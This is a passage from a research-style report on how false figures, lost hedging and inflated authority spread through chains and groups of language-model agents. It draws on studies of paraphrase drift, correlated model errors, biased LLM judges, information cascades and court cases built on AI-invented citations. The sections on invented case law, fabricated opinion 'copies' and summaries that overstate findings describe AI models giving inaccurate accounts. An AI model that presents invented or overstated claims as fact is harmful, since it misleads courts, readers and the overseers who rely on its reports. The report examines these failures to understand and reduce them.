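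A likely reason is that some errors are easier to spot than others, whatever the stage. The four-state model can't represent this difference because it puts every error at a given stage into the same state. It also treats the loss of detectability as practically irreversible, yet of the 55 listed errors that both detectors missed in the calculations, 13 were detected again in the prose.

Even allowing for these objections, both detectors did much better on raw figures than on anything made from them. The design of number matching partly explains its decline, because a program that compares numbers without recalculating them will struggle with a new ratio. GPT-4o did not have this limitation, but its detection rate still fell by 21 points, though some of that drop may again be due to numbers that had been left out.

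### How far the result extends

Planting errors automatically makes it clear what is false, but it also restricts the study to wrong numbers, and fairly large ones. The paper's opening example, which gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, is off by 12.8%, less than the smallest change the program was set to make to a dollar amount. Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5% and expect their checks to catch fewer of them. A program that alters one number at random may also leave it inconsistent with the numbers around it, which would give GPT-4o a clue that might be missing from a model's own, more consistent mistake.

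False figures are harder to detect when they are plausible. In a separate test on the researcher's figures, four other models looked for errors without access to sources. They caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. Overall, the weakest model, Llama 3 70B, caught 51.4% of the errors and the strongest, Qwen3.5, caught 87.0%. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. They are right that reasoning alone cannot expose a wrong number that is entirely believable, but 87% is only the best score among the models they tried.

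Several other figures are projections. Nobody ran Qwen3.5 on the final text. Its estimated detection rate there, 60% to 65%, comes from applying the measured decline to its score on raw figures. The paper also predicts that a six-agent pipeline without checks would let through more than the 60.7% of errors that survived with four agents. Its data suggest the opposite, because the share of planted numbers still present fell at every stage, from 96.8% to 92.2%, 65.9% and 60.7%. The number of claims derived from each error might grow with pipeline length, but the study did not count them. The statement that medical and legal pipelines would behave in the same way is also a conjecture. It is reasonable for pipelines that turn checkable facts into prose, but the rates could be very different.

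### Facts under repeated rewriting

The planted errors were false from the start, but rewriting can also make a true statement false. A small change that goes unnoticed in one version becomes the starting point for the next.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate 450 short texts from English into another language and back 100 times. They split each new English version into individual claims and checked these against the original. For news stories, accuracy fell four to six times as fast through Thai as through French. In one Thai chain, a story about a lorry driver fined for shedding a load of slabs had become one about a bus fined $50,000 by the tenth round. By the hundredth, it was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. When two models shared the work and each round passed through four other languages, only about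 5% of the claims matched the original after ten rounds.

The decline was less steep in some settings. At a temperature close to zero, which makes a model's output almost deterministic, a translation chain through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised. A stricter prompt also helped. Mohamed and colleagues also tested rephrasing in English and found a steadier loss that had not levelled off after a hundred rounds. But their models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and few pipelines translate a report into Thai and back. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) similarly criticises this line of research because most of it uses translation or social content instead of facts from a real task that a program can check.

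Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested tasks closer to office work. They had 19 models make an edit and then undo it, such as splitting an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Each model did ten of these round trips in a row on real documents from 52 fields. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter of the content on average, according to similarity scores designed for each field. GPT-4o lost 85%. Other models have since overtaken the top three.

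Most of the damage came from a few large failures. For each of the three best models, round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. Those errors are worse to inherit, because someone checking the accounts can find a missing entry by counting the rows, but not an incorrect one.

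The size of the loss depends on the material. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python code without losing anything. Models did worse with longer documents and when they had irrelevant files in their context. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the study as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information. The 25% figure should be read as a result of that test, because few people ask for ten reversible reorganisations of the same file without checking it in between.

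### How doubts and limits drop out

A claim can keep all its facts and still become misleading if it loses the words that showed how certain it was. Sometimes this happens before anyone rewrites it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "uncertain decision handoff" for cases in which one component chooses an answer despite uncertainty and passes on only the answer. Suppose the filing is a poor scan and the research agent can't tell whether the revenue is €480 million or €408 million. If the next agent expects a single number in a "revenue" field, it will get one, and nothing in that field will show that the two readings were almost equally likely. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes this fault in a working system, which stored facts, inferences and uncertain claims together and presented them all with equal confidence.

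In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to doubt expressed in a text when models rewrite it. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers or rewrote them as news, and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of an X-ray, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. GPT-5.4-mini judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. Its judgements tracked the average of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator's did, though the annotators often disagreed with one another.

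The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of sentences when paraphrasing scientific findings, up to 75% when rewriting news, and 12.5% to 38% for radiology. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim more certain as to make it less certain, although Llama 3.3 70B more often made radiology claims less certain. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the news sentences, compared with 75% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

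These rates are for single sentences. When the same models worked on whole documents, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims from academic abstracts and in 2% to 5% of the sentences from radiology reports. Belem and colleagues have not validated the whole-document measurement as thoroughly, but it suggests that the single-sentence rates would overstate the problem in a long report.

They also fed paraphrases back to the model that had written them, up to five times. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. With radiology sentences, the shift toward certainty continued over later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. One possible reason is that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, so there were more to lose.

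Once a text has lost its expressions of doubt, a later agent can't restore them from the text alone. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed information through a hundred AI-to-AI steps, and expressions of uncertainty disappeared quickly. It then told the model to present the result to a human reader, but the number of surviving pieces of information rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

Summaries can omit the limits of a finding as well as the doubt about it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the quantity or group it applied to, changing it from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. One abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug had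 controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them.

For medical articles that also had expert-written summaries, the odds of a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). On medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B added broad conclusions in 56% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt, while the three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee counted even a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as broadening, and they did not judge whether the broader claim was justified. The odds ratio therefore includes some harmless changes of tense along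 with serious errors such as an unsupported claim of safety.

Telling a model to be careful is an unreliable remedy. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, a prompt that told models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion. Belem and colleagues had more success when they added an explicit instruction to preserve certainty to two more general ones. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced out, but about 40% of the sentences still changed. The evidence on temperature is also mixed. A setting of zero cut the odds of a broadened conclusion by 76%, and a low setting helped preserve facts in the translation chains, but Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word made claims more certain. A pipeline tuned for factual accuracy could therefore still remove expressions of uncertainty.

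Going back to the original seems to work better. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents had to discover the rules of 56 invented worlds and pass on what they learned in a series of notes, which the researchers graded fact by fact. All six models lost knowledge. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the full record. In the company-report pipeline, this would help only if the record included the filing. If the record began with the research agent's notes, every summary would repeat the €408 million figure.

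## Why a repeated claim looks better supported than it is

If every summary repeats the €408 million figure, someone who finds it in four documents may trust it more than someone who finds it in one, even though all four come from a single misreading of the filing. This is an example of apparent authority, the credibility a claim gains from its form, source or repetition without any added evidence.

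Readers have good reason to trust a figure more if a second agent has compared it with the filing and found that they match, because the comparison would probably have revealed an error. Copying €408 million into another summary adds no such support, because an agent can copy a wrong figure as easily as a right one.

### Where the credibility comes from

The false revenue figure can seem more credible when it appears in a fluent sentence or neat table, comes with a citation to the annual filing, or is included in an official report. The role of the agent that sends it can also make it seem more credible, as can several agents giving the same number.

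Readers rely on these signs because they often work. A sign supports a claim to the extent that it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. Suppose that 90% of the real precedents lawyers mention come with a full citation, but only 5% of misremembered ones do. A full citation then multiplies the odds that a precedent exists by 90/5, or 18. If a language model attaches a full citation to 90% of the real precedents it mentions and 90% of the ones it invents, the factor falls to 1, and the citation is no evidence that the precedent exists.

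These percentages are illustrative, but something like this has happened to legal citations. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily produce fake ones. No lawyer knows every past case, he adds, so "the only way to know it actually exists is to check it".

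A sender's role is good evidence for a claim only if the sender has done the work that the role implies. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report of November 2026 about a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited a made-up case. The newspaper understands that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. A judge would normally assume that a prosecutor had read the case, and here that assumption gave a search result the standing of a lawyer's research. Authoritative wording in a message between agents can have a similar effect.

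A citation can mislead even when its source exists, because the source may not support the claim. Legal research tools that use RAG attach sources to their answers, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that a 2025 article found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Someone who clicks on a citation and sees a real judgment may not check whether it supports the claim.

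A claim in an official document gains credibility from the reputation of the institution that issued it. That reputation usually reflects real procedures, such as review by a second person, but the document looks the same if somebody skipped them.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is the hardest of these signs to judge, because independent agreement is strong evidence. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance of being true equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose each source is four times as likely to support the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Support from one source then multiplies the odds by 4, bringing them to 1, or a 50% chance.

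If three sources support the claim, and their mistakes are independent, the odds become

0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

which is a chance of about 94%. If two of the three merely copied the other, they would have supported the claim whatever the truth was. Each copy multiplies the odds by 1, and the chance stays at 50%. The reader sees the same three statements in both cases. Only their provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what it rests on, can tell the two apart.

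People trying to check a claim sometimes produce another copy of it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which the lawyers were fined $5,000, the court and the other side questioned whether the precedents the lawyers had cited existed. According to the case's entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, the lawyers first stood by the citations and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated these too, and they contained more bogus citations. Because a program that can invent a case can also invent its text, the "copies" did not make the cases any more likely to be real.

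A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake in 2026. The Straits Times reports that a clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft the lawyer had written with Anthropic's Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either absent from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

### Models that copy nothing but err alike

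Two models from different companies may make the same mistake even if they never see each other's answers. They may have learned from much of the same text, or the question may mislead both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often different models give the same wrong answer. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, it counts how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong. It excludes all other questions because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

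On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered incorrectly would give the same answer a third of the time if they chose randomly among those options. The actual rate was 60%. On the larger leaderboard, the random rate would be 12.7%, and the actual rate was 42.3%. Almost every pair exceeded the random rate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who used one to check the other would almost never have seen them disagree on those questions.

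Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company, architecture and size. This doesn't make them a worse choice, since they make fewer errors, but the best models from three different companies may be less independent of each other than they appear.

Random choice may be too low a baseline for judging how often models make the same mistakes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would often choose the same ones. This affects the explanation for the agreement more than its consequence, because agreement on a tempting error is weak evidence whatever made it tempting. Leaderboard answer keys can also be wrong, in which case several accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.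 This could exaggerate the correlation between models' errors, especially among the most accurate models.

Later measurements are consistent with this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined ten language models used as judges of other models' outputs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

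Even a correlation of 0.21 can greatly reduce how much agreement between models supports a claim. The table below applies this correlation to the earlier example. Each model gives the right verdict on 80% of claims, so one verdict in favour multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, and the reader again starts at 20%. In the "gradual" column, some claims are harder than others for all the models, and error rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 20%. In the "all-or-nothing" column, the models give a single shared verdict on 21% of claims and judge the rest independently. Both patterns produce a correlation of exactly 0.21 between any two models.

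| Models that all support the claim | Independent | Correlated, gradual | Correlated, all-or-nothing | Copies of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 81% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 60% | 50% |

In the last row of the all-or-nothing column, support from ten models is weaker evidence than support from three. Ten models that each err on 20% of claims would rarely be unanimous if they judged independently, so unanimity suggests that the claim is one on which they share a verdict. Their agreement is then little better than one model's opinion. Real models surely follow neither pattern exactly, but the gap between 97% and 60% shows that we can't tell from the average correlation alone how much a unanimous panel proves. Hossain and colleagues likewise find that errors shared by most judges affect consensus differently from errors concentrated in a smaller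 group, and that different voting methods suit each case.

Another measure of the loss is the number of independent votes a panel is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts this at about 2.0 to 2.4 for nine judges. A common formula for the number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. It gives 2.0 to 2.4 votes for nine judges if ρ is between about 0.34 and 0.44. Ten judges with ρ at 0.21 are worth about 3.5 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 4.8. The paper tests whether panels can capture disagreement between people, so some of its "errors" may be matters of opinion.

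Changing the type of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised "decision models" from different vendors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. The paper lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, which its data can't separate.

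Errors don't always coincide, as MAKER's votes on puzzle moves showed. Correlation depends on the question as well as the models.

### When one model judges another

Correlated errors cause a problem when a developer uses one model to judge another's answers. Kim and colleagues treated the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge then marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer is different.

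Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right and a weaker model gets 60% right, missing every question the judge misses and some others. If their wrong answers match on 60% of the questions both miss, the judge wrongly marks another 12% of the weaker model's answers as correct and scores it at 72%. The judge would score a perfect model at only 80%.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and understated the scores of better ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between models, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

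For a pipeline, this means that an editor model's approval is least reliable when the text contains errors the editor would have made too. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. This requires someone to know the right answers to those examples.

Kim and colleagues also looked at hiring, where 20 models rated résumés against job descriptions. In their simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have gotten no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so the gap may not all be error. But an applicant rejected by all 20 firms could easily mistake the rejections for 20 separate opinions.

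### Information cascades

Economists had a theory of why agreement can be unreliable long before language models existed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) examines what happens when people decide one after another and can see what earlier people did but not why.

In the simplest version of the model, people choose in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has an independent private signal that is right with probability p. The first person follows their signal. The second can work out the first person's signal from their choice, so the second adopts if both signals are favourable and tosses a coin if they conflict. If the first two people adopt, the third should adopt even with an unfavourable signal, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The third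 person's choice then reveals nothing about their signal, so the fourth faces the same situation and also adopts. This is the start of an informational cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own signal.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. In a long queue, the chance of ending in the wrong one is

(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p at 80%, where each signal is again worth a factor of 4, that probability is about 14%. Deciding in sequence hid information that the group had. If nine people had shared their signals and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

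The number of people who adopt is then only weak evidence that the thing is good. If each person's private signal is right 80% of the time, the first two adoptions multiply the odds that it is good by 6, because the second person may have decided by a coin toss. A thousand more adoptions leave the factor at 6. Two people each reporting a favourable signal would have multiplied the odds by 16.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that having the best-informed person go first can be harmful. If that person's signal is only slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person should copy them, and so should everyone after that. The people further back would be better off if the first person's signal were slightly less accurate than everyone else's, because the second person would then use their own signal.

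A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so little information. One public signal, even if it is weaker than a single person's private signal, can be enough to make people use their own signals again. If each private signal has a 75% chance of being correct, the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade is 81%. It rises to 86% if an average of one public signal arrives over the whole queue, and to 98% with an average of ten.

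Some AI systems resemble this model closely. If several agents vote in turn on whether a figure is right, and each sees the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them, the first two votes can decide the result. Having the agents vote before they see one another's answers avoids this problem, but their errors can still be correlated.

The company-report pipeline fits cascade theory less well. People in a cascade set aside useful private information, but the editor agent doesn't have the filing, so it has no such information to use. Encouraging it to think independently would not help. The theory also assumes that people know who saw what, so they don't count followers as extra evidence. An agent that receives ten matching statements may have no record of who copied whom, so it can become more confident than its evidence allows. The theory rules out such overconfidence and therefore understates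 this risk in AI systems.

Its assumption of independent signals is also optimistic. If models share a mistake, pooling their evidence won't remove it. But seeing what others do isn't harmful in itself. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) notes that it can lead to efficient use of information or to a complete halt in learning.

### How citations built authority in a medical literature

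In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim through the papers that repeated it. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures those fibres. Greenberg collected every English-language paper indexed in PubMed that discussed the claim and recorded which papers each one cited in support, producing a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

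By October 2007, the network contained 220,553 citation chains supporting the claim and 28 critical of it. But the most influential experimental evidence came from four papers, all from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones.

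Counting chains overstates how much was written in support of the claim. A single new paper that cites a well-connected review adds a chain for every route through that review. This is how supportive chains could grow 777-fold between 1996 and 2007 while supportive citations grew sevenfold. The claim got its apparent authority through such reviews. Four of them, all from one research group, lay on 95% of all the chains, but none reported new data on the claim. Greenberg calls the growth of support for a claim through such papers "amplification", and he does not use the word for growth in the number of errors.

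Some of the papers also changed the meaning of the findings they cited. One experimental study found none of the proteins in question in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of supportive citations. Another paper suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that the deposits come first. Greenberg found the idea that they come first in 27 papers with 37 supporting citations, nine of which were to papers that didn't address the timing.

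To test whether neglecting contrary data mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities by the same computational measure. The original ranking therefore depended on which papers authors chose to cite. The simulation does not show that the claim was false, and a study of one claim, which Greenberg selected himself, cannot show how common the problem is.

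In a more recent parallel, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* built citation networks for two sets of claims, one about food and one about water. The water network alone had 2,926 documents. The study calculated how many citation chains ended in a document that either gave no source for the claim or did not make it.

The pipeline's writer and editor agents are like the review papers. They pass the revenue figure on without examining new data, but a reader may still count them as support. The change from "may" to a statement of fact also resembles the loss of hedging that Belem and colleagues measured when models rewrite scientific sentences. The causes can be different, though. Scientists have theories, colleagues and grants to defend, and Greenberg found the same distortions in funding proposals. A summarising agent can leave out contrary evidence without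 any such motive, because it was told to write 300 words.

Greenberg could reconstruct the citation network because scientific papers list their sources. Agents that exchange plain text may leave no such record, which would make a false consensus among them harder to trace, even if it formed in minutes instead of years.

### From a lawyer's filing to a court's order

In a Georgia divorce case, invented precedents passed from a lawyer's filing into a judge's decision. Judge Watkins's 2025 opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* sets out each step. A court had granted the divorce in 2022 after the husband notified his wife, who had moved to Texas, by publishing a notice. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

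The husband's attorney filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. The trial court then denied the wife's request in an order that relied on two of them. The appeals court noted that the order purports to have been prepared by the husband's attorney. If so, the filing and the order were one source, and the judge's signature gave the citations a court's authority without adding a check. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate that the two cases are real and multiplies the odds by 4 for each independent source. Counting the filing and the order separately would raise the estimate to 80%, instead of the 50% the reader would reach by treating the order as a copy.

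The order also gained a more formal kind of authority, because appeals courts in Georgia normally presume that the trial court followed the law when they have no transcript of the hearing. The wife had not supplied one, and the husband argued that the appeals court therefore could not review the trial court's findings. The presumption is sensible when judges have checked the law they cite, but here it would have protected the error from review.

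The wife overcame the presumption by pointing out that neither case existed. The attorney did not respond to this point in the brief, which cited 15 cases. Seven appeared to be fictitious, and four were real but irrelevant. One of the fictitious cases supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal, something Georgia's appeals court had ruled out more than 30 years earlier. The appeals court cancelled the trial court's order, required a new hearing and fined the attorney $2,500, the most it could.

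A language model probably invented the cases. The court made no finding about who or what put them into the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had prepared the brief. It noted that the share of bogus citations was consistent with a general-purpose model, citing a study in which older models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. That is weak support, because the error rate on such questions does not measure the share of false citations in a brief.

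Invented cases nearly reached an order in California too. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge overseeing part of a federal case, admitted that he had first thought a filing's fake citations were real and had "almost" included them, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). He discovered the problem when he could not verify some of the citations. The law firms had to pay $31,100.

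Nobody knows how often such citations get through. Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The vendor Vaquill, which consulted it on 12 October, reported that it listed 2,184 cases as of 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. Most are decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, although Charlotin includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

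One filing can contain many false citations, so the total is not a count of them, and it gives little indication of how many reached a judge's own reasoning. It is also far from complete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) observes that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that courts don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. A fake case that a judge accepts without question is among the least likely to appear in the database.

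### How an invented reference can acquire a record

A false citation can also gain authority from the databases people use to check citations. Google Scholar, for example, marks a result "[CITATION]" when it has found documents that cite a work but hasn't found the work itself. This is useful for old books that aren't online, but it also means that a reference can get an entry without anyone having seen the work it names.

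Suppose a model invents an article with a plausible title, and a researcher leaves the reference in a published paper. An index that builds entries from reference lists may then list the article with one citation. A second researcher, whose own model has suggested the same article, searches for the title and finds the entry. It seems to confirm that the article exists, so the second researcher cites it and the count rises to two, even though the entry came from the original error. Correlated errors make this more likely, since models that tend to invent similar references will send more people to the same entry.

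This sequence is hypothetical. Documented examples are easier to trace in court, where the opposing party has a reason to look up every cited case and a judge may publish what went wrong. Scholarly references rarely get checked this closely. Readers can avoid being misled by looking for the article itself, since an index entry or citation count may come only from other people's reference lists.

Corrections can also leave a record of the false claim. The appendix to *Shahid v. Esaam* lists the invented cases with their volume and page numbers, so a search for one may now lead to a genuine appeals court opinion. The opinion calls the cases fictitious, but a program that only matches names and numbers could count it as another citation. Legal publishers therefore have to decide how to display nonexistent authorities that appear in real documents, a question that UNC Law Library discusses.

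## How errors spread through groups of agents

In a pipeline, a false claim only moves forward, but when agents read one another's messages, it can also return to the agent that introduced it. Suppose the research, analyst and writer agents share one conversation instead of passing text down a line. The research agent posts its misread revenue figure of €408 million, and the other two use it in their replies. The research agent then reads two messages that seem to confirm the figure.

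A group's topology is the pattern of which agents read which others. In a chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. In a star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with workers, who don't read one another. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent. How far a false claim spreads depends on the topology, how readily agents adopt the claim, and how often they drop it. Xie and colleagues combine these factors in a model structured like those used to study epidemics.

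### The model, step by step

The model follows one false claim at a time. Let A be the adjacency matrix, whose entry a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t. The average of s_i(t) over all agents is the coverage, S(t). The group has reached a "false consensus" if coverage rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

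Two numbers describe the agents' behaviour. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent holding the claim gets a particular reader to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

If agent i reads agent j, the chance that j has adopted the claim and passes it on is βs_j(t), so the chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − βs_j(t). Agent i may read several agents. If their attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

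f_i(t) = 1 − ∏_j [1 − β a_ij s_j(t)]

With β at 30%, an agent has a 30% chance of adopting the claim if one of the agents it reads has adopted it, 51% if two have and 66% if three have.

An agent can have the claim in the next round because it already had it and kept it, or because it has just taken it up. Adding the two gives

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + [1 − s_i(t)] f_i(t)

Early on, when every s_i(t) is small, this becomes simpler. Nearly all agents are still free of the claim, so 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1. An agent will rarely hear the claim from two others in the same round, so the product reduces to a sum:

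s_i(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) s_i(t) + β Σ_j a_ij s_j(t)

For all agents together, this is s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Multiplying by the same matrix round after round eventually scales the result by a fixed factor, which here is 1 − δ + βρ(A). The claim grows from a small start if this factor is above 1, which means that

βρ(A) > δ

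ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It is the factor by which the number of routes through the group multiplies with each extra step. In a mesh of three agents, each agent's message reaches the other two, so the number of routes doubles at each step and ρ(A) is 2. In a star with one hub and two workers, the hub's message reaches both workers but each worker's reply reaches only the hub, so the number of routes doubles every two steps and ρ(A) is √2, or about 1.41. In a one-way chain, the last agent has no readers, so every route ends there and ρ(A) is 0.

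The table compares these three arrangements for agents with β at 20% and δ at 30%, which are illustrative values.

| Three agents in a | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 2 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Star | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

An error would grow among the same three agents in a mesh but not in a star. If each agent in the mesh starts with a 1% chance of having adopted the claim, that chance rises in the next round to 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.1%. Growth slows as more agents adopt the claim, because fewer are left to adopt it, and in the full equation coverage levels off at about 23%. When the condition is met, a small error therefore grows at first but doesn't necessarily spread to every agent.

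The model treats each attempt to persuade a reader as independent, so three agents that copied one source get three separate chances, even though their copies add no evidence. It also lets an agent drop the claim in one round and accept it again in the next, as if it had never had a reason to reject it.

Related models relax some of these assumptions. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, distinguish hearing a claim from adopting it, and add a state for agents that have rejected the claim and still have the correction available. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds new hallucinations in every round, so some error remains even when old claims die out. Both models still have a threshold that depends on a spectral radius.

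### Why the condition fails for a chain

Xie and colleagues fitted their model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. They planted a random codeword and counted the agents whose output contained it. The codeword had no meaning, so this part of the study tests how text travels between agents, not how easily a falsehood persuades them.

The table gives the fitted values for three topologies. The spectral radii follow from the networks described in the paper's appendix.

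| Five agents in a | ρ(A) | β | δ | βρ(A) − δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.46 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 92% |

The condition predicts no growth for the chain, but the codeword reached 92% coverage. According to the appendix, the chain has only four links, each leading from one agent to the next, so a hidden loop cannot explain this result. Even one backward link between neighbours would have raised ρ(A) to 1.

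The explanation is that the condition's prediction of no growth holds in the long run, and the experiment lasted only five rounds. Suppose the first agent has certainly adopted the claim and the others have not. With the fitted values of β and δ, the full equation gives coverage of 20% at the start, then 38%, 57%, 75% and 93% over the next four rounds, so the claim moves along the line about as fast as it can. Coverage falls only much later. The first agent doesn't read the other agents' output, so it can't pick the claim up again after dropping it, and the rest of the chain eventually drops it too. At a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, the chance that the first agent still holds the claim takes about 138 rounds to halve.

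For a pipeline that runs only once, the earlier sum for counting derived claims is more useful. Replacing m with β = 0.92 gives an expected 4.3 adopters in a chain of five agents, or 85% of the chain. An error in a chain never multiplies, since each agent has only one reader, but it can still reach every agent. The company-report pipeline is a chain, so its spectral radius of zero doesn't rule out the swapped digits spreading through all of it.

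Niu and colleagues state their threshold for networks in which every agent can reach every other through some series of links, a condition called irreducibility. A one-way chain does not meet this condition. They also point out that topology can affect how far an error reaches and how much it grows in the short term, even where it does not affect the threshold.

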